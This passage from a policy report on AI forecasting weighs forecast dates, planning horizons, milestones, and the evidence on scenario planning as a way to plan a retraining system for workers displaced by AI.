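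The table also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers, as summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted this RAND report and researchers checked it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is being dated | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
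| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
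| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The AI Futures dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. They would be later if governments or companies agreed to pause, as Lifland and colleagues want them to.

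### What the dates refer to

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from differing definitions. An automated coder only has to write software, while AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, has to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, counselling and teaching. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2029 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

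Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes as a result. Forecasters often use the same words for all three. In 2028, an AI company might have a system that can run a payroll. A typical employer might start using it in 2031, after its software contract ends, and wages for payroll clerks might not fall until 2034. A forecaster could reasonably call any of these the year AI transformed payroll.

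The survey of AI researchers put full automation of labour 69 years after its other date, and at least part of that gap probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told people to consider feasibility and not adoption in both questions. Sarma and colleagues also note that different framings of the same definition can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

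Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and still had medians more than two years apart. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

The department mostly needs dates for deployment and its effects on workers, but nearly all the forecasts in the table are about capability. It can estimate deployment dates by adding a delay to the capability dates. If capable systems arrive in 2028 and employers take two to twelve years to hand over the work, the change falls between 2030 and 2040, which is within the department's horizon. If capable systems arrive in 2050, the change comes long after the end of the new retraining system's planned life. The department therefore needs to prepare both for a change before 2041 and for no change by then, without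 having to decide between 2032 and 2036.

### A short horizon with frequent revision

A team could respond to this uncertainty by looking only two or three years ahead and revising often. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Recent forecasts support this advice, since Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to November 2027 in about eight months.

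But writing scenarios takes time. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenarios, during which a measure that doubles every four months would have grown fourfold. The Government Office for Science published its 2023 scenarios in April 2025. Teams can update a few numbers every quarter, but they probably can't consult 70 experts and rewrite five scenarios that often.

Decisions are even harder to revise than scenarios. If the department had redesigned its courses each time Kokotajlo changed his median in 2026, it would have started three designs without finishing any. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to effects already observed, such as job losses. That would work for unemployment benefits, which a government can raise within months, but not for a system that needs five years to produce its first graduates.

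A short horizon suits decisions that the department can easily reverse, such as which software a college teaches next year, but it can't justify the whole rebuild.

### A long horizon

A long horizon covers the whole life of the rebuild and gives ageing time to have an effect. But anyone who writes "AI in 2041" has to choose from a very wide range of capabilities, and may choose a slightly better version of today's systems.

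The department can partly avoid this by describing outcomes, as the Government Office for Science does. A scenario for 2041 could specify that employers advertise half as many junior office jobs as in 2026, and that most people who lose such jobs are over 50, without specifying how AI works or how long its tasks are. Fast AI progress might produce that result, but so might moderate progress if employers are eager to adopt AI.

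This doesn't help with the most extreme forecasts. If AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything before 2028, the department can't assume that retraining will still lead to a job in 2041. It should acknowledge that limit and avoid inventing details for such a world. But it can still consider which commitments it would regret, such as a fifteen-year lease on teaching buildings.

The claim about employers' use of AI depends less on the pace of development than one might expect, because existing systems would remain in place even if development paused.

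A broad legal ban or an accident that frightened employers could make the claim false. More than 70% of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for changes in governance. The department can reasonably extend the claim to 2041 and then test its plan against a shock in which employers have to withdraw AI from sensitive work.

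### Several horizons at once

The department already plans to use two dates, 2034 and 2041, much as the Government Office for Science does with 2030 and 2040.

The risk is that writers simply extend the near-date scenario to the far date, for example by assuming that AI progress will stay slow after 2034 because it was slow before. The Government Office for Science partly guards against this by allowing its scenarios to turn into one another and by including late breakthroughs in the outlook for its Slow Burn scenario.

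The department could do the same. If each of its four scenarios could lead to any of the four by 2041, there would be 16 paths, 12 of them with a change of scenario. Ministers won't read 16 stories, but one or two of those 12 would be enough to test the plan. The most useful is probably the move from Held Back in 2034 to Overtaken in 2041, in which ministers might close the new system just before they needed it.

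Adding an earlier date also makes sense. Design will take until 2028, and the department will commit most of the money only after that. By the end of 2028, it will know whether a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, provided AI companies disclose it. If the department waits until after that date to sign large contracts, it can learn something about the accuracy of the fastest forecasts with little change to its schedule.

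In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. This is a good test for a set of dates, but the department can't fully pass the first half because no system it starts in 2026 will have graduates in 2027. It could at least prepare emergency income support for people who lose their jobs before the courses are ready.

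### A horizon tied to a capability milestone

A team can also set its horizon at a stated level of AI capability, which makes disagreement about speed less damaging. Planners who expect AI to reach that level in 2028 can agree with those who expect it in 2038 on what should be ready when it does.

Many popular milestones are hard to observe, however. Whether an automated coder has been achieved depends on what a company would prefer to do with its engineers, which outsiders may never find out. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that even researchers allowed inside a company may not be able to publish what they learn. Task time horizons are public, but Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear which finite length, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

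Sarma and colleagues offer two milestones as triggers for reassessing plans: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. These are concrete enough to debate, though someone would still have to define what counts as automating research. Both would give national security officials useful warning, but the department could learn little from them about demand for bookkeepers.

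A deployment milestone would suit the department better. It could bring the 2034 review forward if its regular survey of employers showed that a third of large employers had handed their payroll to AI, the event it used in its cross-impact analysis. By then some clerks would already have lost their jobs, so the department could use a capability milestone as an earlier warning to survey more often, without changing its courses.

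The department therefore has good reason to combine dates with a milestone. It would decide on contracts at the end of 2028, review the system in 2034 or when the payroll milestone arrives, whichever comes first, and use 2041 to check for lasting mistakes.

### Does AI end scenario planning?

Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, would probably think even this plan is misguided. In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), he argues that scenario planning works well with one critical uncertainty, such as the oil price, but that AI has too many. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI's development, including quantum computing, robotics and wearable devices, and says they have 16,777,239 combinations. Nobody can follow that many, so he thinks organisations should stop trying to guess the future and learn by using AI.

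The number is wrong. With 24 technologies, the number of possible selections of any size is:

2²⁴ = 16,777,216

Michel's figure, which he says he calculated with ChatGPT, is 23 more than the maximum number of combinations, even counting the one that includes nothing. There are only 276 pairs, but nobody could follow all 16 million combinations either, so correcting the figure doesn't answer his argument.

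A better reply is that the same calculation would rule out planning for almost anything. Someone could list 24 things that affect the oil market, such as wars, tax rates and the reserves of each producer, and get the same number of combinations. Wack's team at Shell dealt with many such factors, and still ruled out most of the futures with plentiful supply by studying individual producers. One sound judgement about two of Michel's technologies could likewise remove up to a quarter of the combinations.

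Michel also expects scenarios to be likely, but no detailed scenario can be. If 24 developments each had an independent 50% chance of happening, every combination of outcomes, including the one that actually happens, would have a chance of one in almost 17 million. The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, because it uses them to test policies.

Planning is possible even if progress is exponential. An exponential trend would be easy to project if everyone knew the growth rate, but small differences in the rate compound, which is a reason to use several scenarios instead of one forecast.

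Michel is more convincing when he argues that interacting technologies can produce outcomes nobody would foresee from current trends. A team can't include an outcome it hasn't imagined, and a plan that survives four scenarios may fail in a fifth. The OECD team's stalled scenario also went out of date almost immediately. A defender of scenario planning can reply that some important facts don't depend on AI, such as the number of people who will be over 55 in 2036. This supports the department's claim about ageing but not its choice of scenarios.

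Michel's alternative is a cycle of six steps: educate, embrace, execute, evolve, explore and evaluate. This is good advice for a company that can drop a failed AI project after a month. The department could follow some of it by testing a few short courses in 2027 and keeping those that get people into work. But choosing which courses to test requires some view of which jobs might exist. The results would also show only which courses worked with the AI systems and employers of 2027.

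Experiments are useful for commitments that can be reversed quickly, and scenarios for those that last many years. A pilot course needs only a very short planning horizon because ministers can close it after a year, while a lease that runs to 2041 needs a long one. The more of the new system the department can build from courses it can change or close cheaply, the less it will lose if it is wrong about the pace of AI.

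## Whether these methods improve judgement and decisions

The adult-skills department has worked for months on drivers, scenarios and dates, and its finance director might reasonably ask whether any of it helps. Supporters of scenario planning often treat three claims as one: that scenarios widen people's thinking, that they improve decisions, and that organisations using them get better results. But one can be true without the others. Officials might imagine more futures and still choose the wrong retraining system, or choose well and get poor results through bad luck.

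Most writers on scenario planning explain how to do it and assert that it works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that these writers rarely support the features they recommend with robust evidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched for experiments on managers' judgement and found three, all with students as participants.

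### Wider thinking

People tend to be overconfident about uncertain quantities. When they give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, far more than one in ten of those ranges usually miss it. Scenarios might correct this by reminding people how differently things could turn out.

In Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin, with a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, suggesting they had become less confident. The study had no control group, so they may have widened their ranges just because they were asked twice. Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment, as summarised by Phadnis and colleagues, had a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than those who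 hadn't.

The students in Schoemaker's experiment knew more about their topics, which may explain the difference. Neither result shows that anyone became more accurate. A student who predicts a profit margin between −50% and 80% will nearly always be right, but that range is too wide to be useful.

Researchers can also measure wider thinking by whether people notice things they would otherwise have missed. A research round-up by the World Economic Forum (2023) describes organisations that planned together for the uncertainty of Brexit. Participants identified new elements in their surroundings and came to see that they could jointly influence some developments. This is plausible, since a college and an employer know different things about the same job market, but they might have learned as much from an ordinary meeting.

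### Better decisions

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on their wording. A minister may approve a course after hearing that 70% of its students find work, and reject it after hearing that 30% don't. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves.

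*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation experiment in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who analysed several scenarios were better at switching, apparently because they came to believe in a new strategy. How much the analysis helped depended on how well they had been doing before. Since players could succeed only by changing strategy, the experiment couldn't test whether scenario analysis also leads people to abandon strategies that still work.

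Phadnis and colleagues' own study is closer to the department's situation, because it involved experts and real public investments. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. In the first two, the experts said beforehand whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then read and discussed one scenario and judged the investments again. In the afternoon they heard from groups that had worked on other scenarios, and judged the investments a third time.

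Between the first and last rounds, participants changed 55% of their judgements at a state transport department and almost 70% at an ocean port. At the port, average confidence was 81% both before and after the scenarios, so the scenarios didn't make people more cautious overall.

After one scenario, experts mostly changed their judgements to fit it. When a group at the port thought an investment would be useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When it thought an investment would be wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% across all investments. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random among experts from similar organisations, so two equally knowledgeable people could form different opinions of the same investment because they had received different scenarios.

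This is evidence that the method influenced judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements improved. Group discussion may also explain part of the effect, because the groups' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Experts who had been completely certain changed only about 37% of their judgements. They may have been the best informed, or the most in need of reconsidering.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, while the most flexible only set money aside. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share favouring the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

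That is encouraging for a department choosing between short contracts and long leases, but there are reasons for some caution. There was no control group, so a day of talking to colleagues might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them. And flexibility usually costs money, so a shift towards it is an improvement only if the agency will need it.

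Scenarios can't improve decisions if decision-makers ignore them. The European Environment Agency, in a review of 52 studies, warns that even well-made scenarios may have no effect on policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support or don't fit the institution. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues report that managers at Fazer, a Finnish food company, concluded that scenarios are too easily put aside unless they are part of the existing strategy process.

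### Better results

The most impressive figures come from a study of large European companies, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018). In 2008, Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed managers about their companies' foresight practices and how complex and volatile their markets were. They called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its needs, then looked at its performance in 2015.

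According to slides by Rohrbeck (2018), vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% for all companies, and their market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25%. The usual summary is that vigilant companies were 33% more profitable and grew 200% faster.

The sample is small for such large claims. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 companies, of which 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. Aarhus University, where Rohrbeck was a professor, says the researchers followed 70 companies and that only one in five prepared strategically for the future. That would be about 14 companies, so one or two exceptional performers could raise the average considerably.

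A more basic problem is that well-managed companies may both do more foresight and earn more, without either causing the other. Rohrbeck and Kum compared companies within the same industry and measured foresight seven years before performance, so profits in 2015 cannot have paid for foresight in 2008. But a company that was already thriving in 2008 could afford a foresight team and may have just continued to thrive. Share prices were also collapsing in the autumn of 2008, so later growth partly reflects how hard the crisis had hit each company.

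Even if foresight did cause the difference, scenario planning might account for little of it. The survey covered practices from spotting early signs of change to building prototypes, and a company's score depended on the weakest of three groups of practices.

Companies that did more foresight than they needed also performed badly. The business school EDHEC quotes Rohrbeck's explanation that companies too focused on the future may neglect the present. It is also possible that companies in trouble start to worry more about the future, and the same data can't show whether the excess foresight or the poor performance came first.

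### Why good stories distort probabilities

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely but often makes it feel more likely. The department's Overtaken scenario needs fast AI progress, a large handover of work to AI, and tight budgets. Suppose fast progress has a 50% chance, a large handover has a 60% chance if progress is fast, and tight budgets have a 50% chance if both happen. The chance of all three is:

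0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%

A good writer can explain how cheap AI systems lead employers to cut office jobs, and how lost wages then reduce tax revenue. Each step seems to follow from the last, and a minister who has just read the story might put the chance of it happening at 35%.

Philip Tetlock reported this pattern among experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. After working through detailed scenarios, they gave higher probabilities to many of the possible outcomes, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Open-minded experts were especially susceptible because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

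The department's ministers might answer like this:

| Future | Before reading the stories | After reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Lean Years | 15% | 30% |
| Catching Up | 10% | 25% |
| Held Back | 15% | 30% |
| Overtaken | 15% | 35% |
| The four combinations without a story | 45% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 150% |

Dividing every figure in the last column by 1.5 would bring the total back to 100%, but Overtaken would still have a 23% chance instead of 15%. The combinations without a story would fall from 45% to 20% only because nobody wrote about them.

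People often judge a detailed combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker thought that scenario planning benefits from this mistake, because it makes unfamiliar futures easier to believe in and so can counteract overconfidence about the familiar one. If he is right, scenarios that open people's minds will also tend to make their probability estimates less accurate. The department should therefore ask people for probabilities before they read the scenarios, or ask people who won't read them.

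### Whether to state probabilities

The Government Office for Science doesn't assign probabilities to its AI scenarios, and argues that deep uncertainty can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. The scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, since the future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. It would therefore be hard to say what a 20% chance of the Slow Burn scenario meant.

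A scenario can also be useful without a probability. Ramirez and colleagues describe a scenario exercise at Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells employee benefits. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. Workshop participants received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces many workers, and worked out how each kind of outcome could come about by 2040. This helped the company see how much its strategy for 2030 relied on one view of AI and jobs, without anyone having to decide which claim was more likely. The account is favourable, but a manager at Unum co-wrote it.

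The argument for stating probabilities is that decisions depend on them whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose that short contracts would cost the department an extra €10 million and would save it €100 million if Overtaken happened. The contracts are worth buying, on average, if the chance of Overtaken is above:

10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Ministers who refuse to discuss probabilities still act as if the chance is above or below 10% when they decide whether to sign the contracts. Estimates of 15% and 23% both favour signing, so ministers don't need a precise figure. If the contracts cost €20 million, the threshold would be 20%, so it would be worth finding out which estimate was closer.

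Stated probabilities also let people check their judgement later, which is why Horowitz and Tetlock wanted them in American intelligence reports.

Ramirez and colleagues think that judging what is probable is impossible under deep uncertainty. That seems too strong, given how well specialists identified future nuclear powers 25 years ahead. But it's much easier to estimate the chance of one well-defined event than of a whole scenario. It's probably better to assign probabilities to events that would occur in only some scenarios, rather than to the scenarios themselves.

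### From a scenario to a forecast question

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed that planners use scenarios to decide what to ask about the future, and that forecasters answer questions that would resolve soon. The same year, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Future Indices*, which breaks broad strategic questions into measurable indicators for a crowd to forecast.

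For the department, the steps might look like this:

1. Strategic question: should it rebuild the retraining system?
2. Scenarios: employers hand over little work to AI in Held Back and much in Overtaken.
3. Signpost: the share of large employers that have handed their payroll to AI.
4. Forecast question: will at least 10% of large employers report this in the department's survey of autumn 2028, just before it signs the main contracts?

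The signpost is useful because the answer should differ between the two scenarios. A record score on a coding test would be a poor signpost, because AI improves quickly in both.

Suppose the department thinks there is a 40% chance that employers will hand over much of their work by 2034. If they are heading that way, it expects a 70% chance of a "yes" in 2028. Otherwise it expects only 20%. The overall chance of a "yes" is:

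(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 + 0.12 = 40%

A "yes" answer raises the chance of a large handover to 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 70%, and a "no" lowers it to 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 20%. Either result would be a good reason to look at the contracts again.

The department could learn something before 2028 by putting the question to a panel of forecasters in 2027. If they gave "yes" a 60% chance instead of 40%, the department's figures would imply an 80% chance of a large handover. The department would then have to accept that estimate, explain why the panel was wrong, or admit that the signpost didn't distinguish the scenarios as well as it had thought.

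Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional questions. The department could ask what share of displaced clerks would be back in work by 2034 if it rebuilt the system, and what share if it didn't. But it could check only one of those forecasts, because it will either rebuild the system or keep it.

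Forecasts about AI have done best when the target was clear. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 1995 textbook that plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most forecasts of "machine intelligence" had no comparable rating to extend.

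Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of experts what researchers on AI forecasting should work on, and 12 completed the final round. High priorities included using forecasts to guide action and checking forecasts that had only partly resolved. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still find too few resolved forecasts to tell how reliable the forecasters are. Short-term questions would help by producing more resolved forecasts, although someone who is right about payroll in 2028 may be wrong about 2041. There is also little evidence so far on whether organisations that follow all four steps make better decisions.

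### What changed between the British editions

The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios for the same year, which allows a rare comparison. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five scenarios that its team wrote quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. An annex to the 2026 edition matches the new scenarios to the old ones. Four of the five new ones have a close match, and the table shows how their scores changed.

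| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

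Half of the 20 scores changed. (The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.)

Most of these changes seem to be sensible corrections to the design of the scenario set rather than responses to events. The Office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because widespread job losses would require many firms to use AI, which was equally true in 2023. It lowered capability in Open Frontier so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. Much of the change in Take-Off comes from merging two old scenarios about AI systems that people can't fully control.

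The capability scores are especially easy to misread because a 1 in the 2026 edition starts from the better systems of 2026, so it represents more capability than a 1 did before. The scores fell or stayed the same in all four scenarios, although the Office had seen dramatic progress between editions.

Events have tested AI Disappoints more than any other scenario. In it, AI had improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s, and uptake was mixed. The scenario already looks wrong about improvement. By the Office's figures, METR's task time horizon rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and the Office now says that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The scenario has held up better on uptake, as only around one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

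The 2023 team also left out largely favourable scenarios because it wanted to test policies against difficult futures. A reader who took the five scenarios as the full range of possibilities would have got a gloomier picture than the team intended. Augmented Growth partly corrects this.

### Scoring one path and scoring a set

Mistakes are easier to find in a single story with dates. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the coming years one by one. He correctly expected great excitement about chatbots that were fun to talk to but unreliable. He also expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level, so his date was about three years too late.

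The essay is a good argument for writing down specific predictions, but it is weak evidence that such stories are usually accurate, because people remember it for how much of it came true. A fair test would also include all the similar stories from 2021 that people have forgotten.

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo wrote with others, has had a more systematic check. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. It could make this estimate only because the scenario contained numbers. At 65% of the pace, a milestone that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about 37 months instead of 24, and at 75% it would take 32. Critics and supporters can disagree about whether the scenario was close, but they are at least arguing about the same figure.

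However, the project graded its own work, and a different choice of measures might have given a different average. Comparing the scenario with other forecasts from early 2025 would be more informative, because someone who had just extended the existing trends might have done better or worse than 65%.

A set of scenarios is much harder to grade. Its writers don't say which one they expect, and a wide enough set will contain something that resembles whatever happens. The 2023 British set had powerful open models in one scenario and companies controlling the best systems in another, so it was bound to be partly right about access. A scenario can also look wrong because people acted on it, for example if ministers read about mass unemployment and prevent it.

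Reading a single scenario can also bias people's judgement. The transport experts' views moved towards whichever scenario they had spent the morning with, and readers of AI 2027 may do the same. A minister who reads only one vivid account of 2027 will probably give it too much weight, even if its writers describe it honestly as one possibility.

The department can keep its four scenarios and make them easier to grade by giving each one figures for 2034. For example, the share of large employers that have handed over their payroll might be 5% in Lean Years and 60% in Overtaken. In 2034 officials could check whether the real figure fell within that range, and consider how wide the range was. A result of 30% would deserve little credit, because many other results would also have fallen between 5% and 60%. It would deserve more if the range had been 20% to 35%.
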